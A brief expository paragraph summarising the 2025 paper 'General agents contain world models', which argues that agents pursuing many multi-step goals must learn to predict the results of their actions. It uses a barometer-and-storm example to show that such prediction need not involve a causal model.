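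*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that agents able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals in one environment must have learned to predict the results of their actions, while agents that care only about the immediate result need not have. Agents can make these predictions without a causal model of the variables. An agent might correctly predict that an action will be followed by low pressure, a falling barometer needle and a storm, without having learned that moving the needle alone would not cause the storm.
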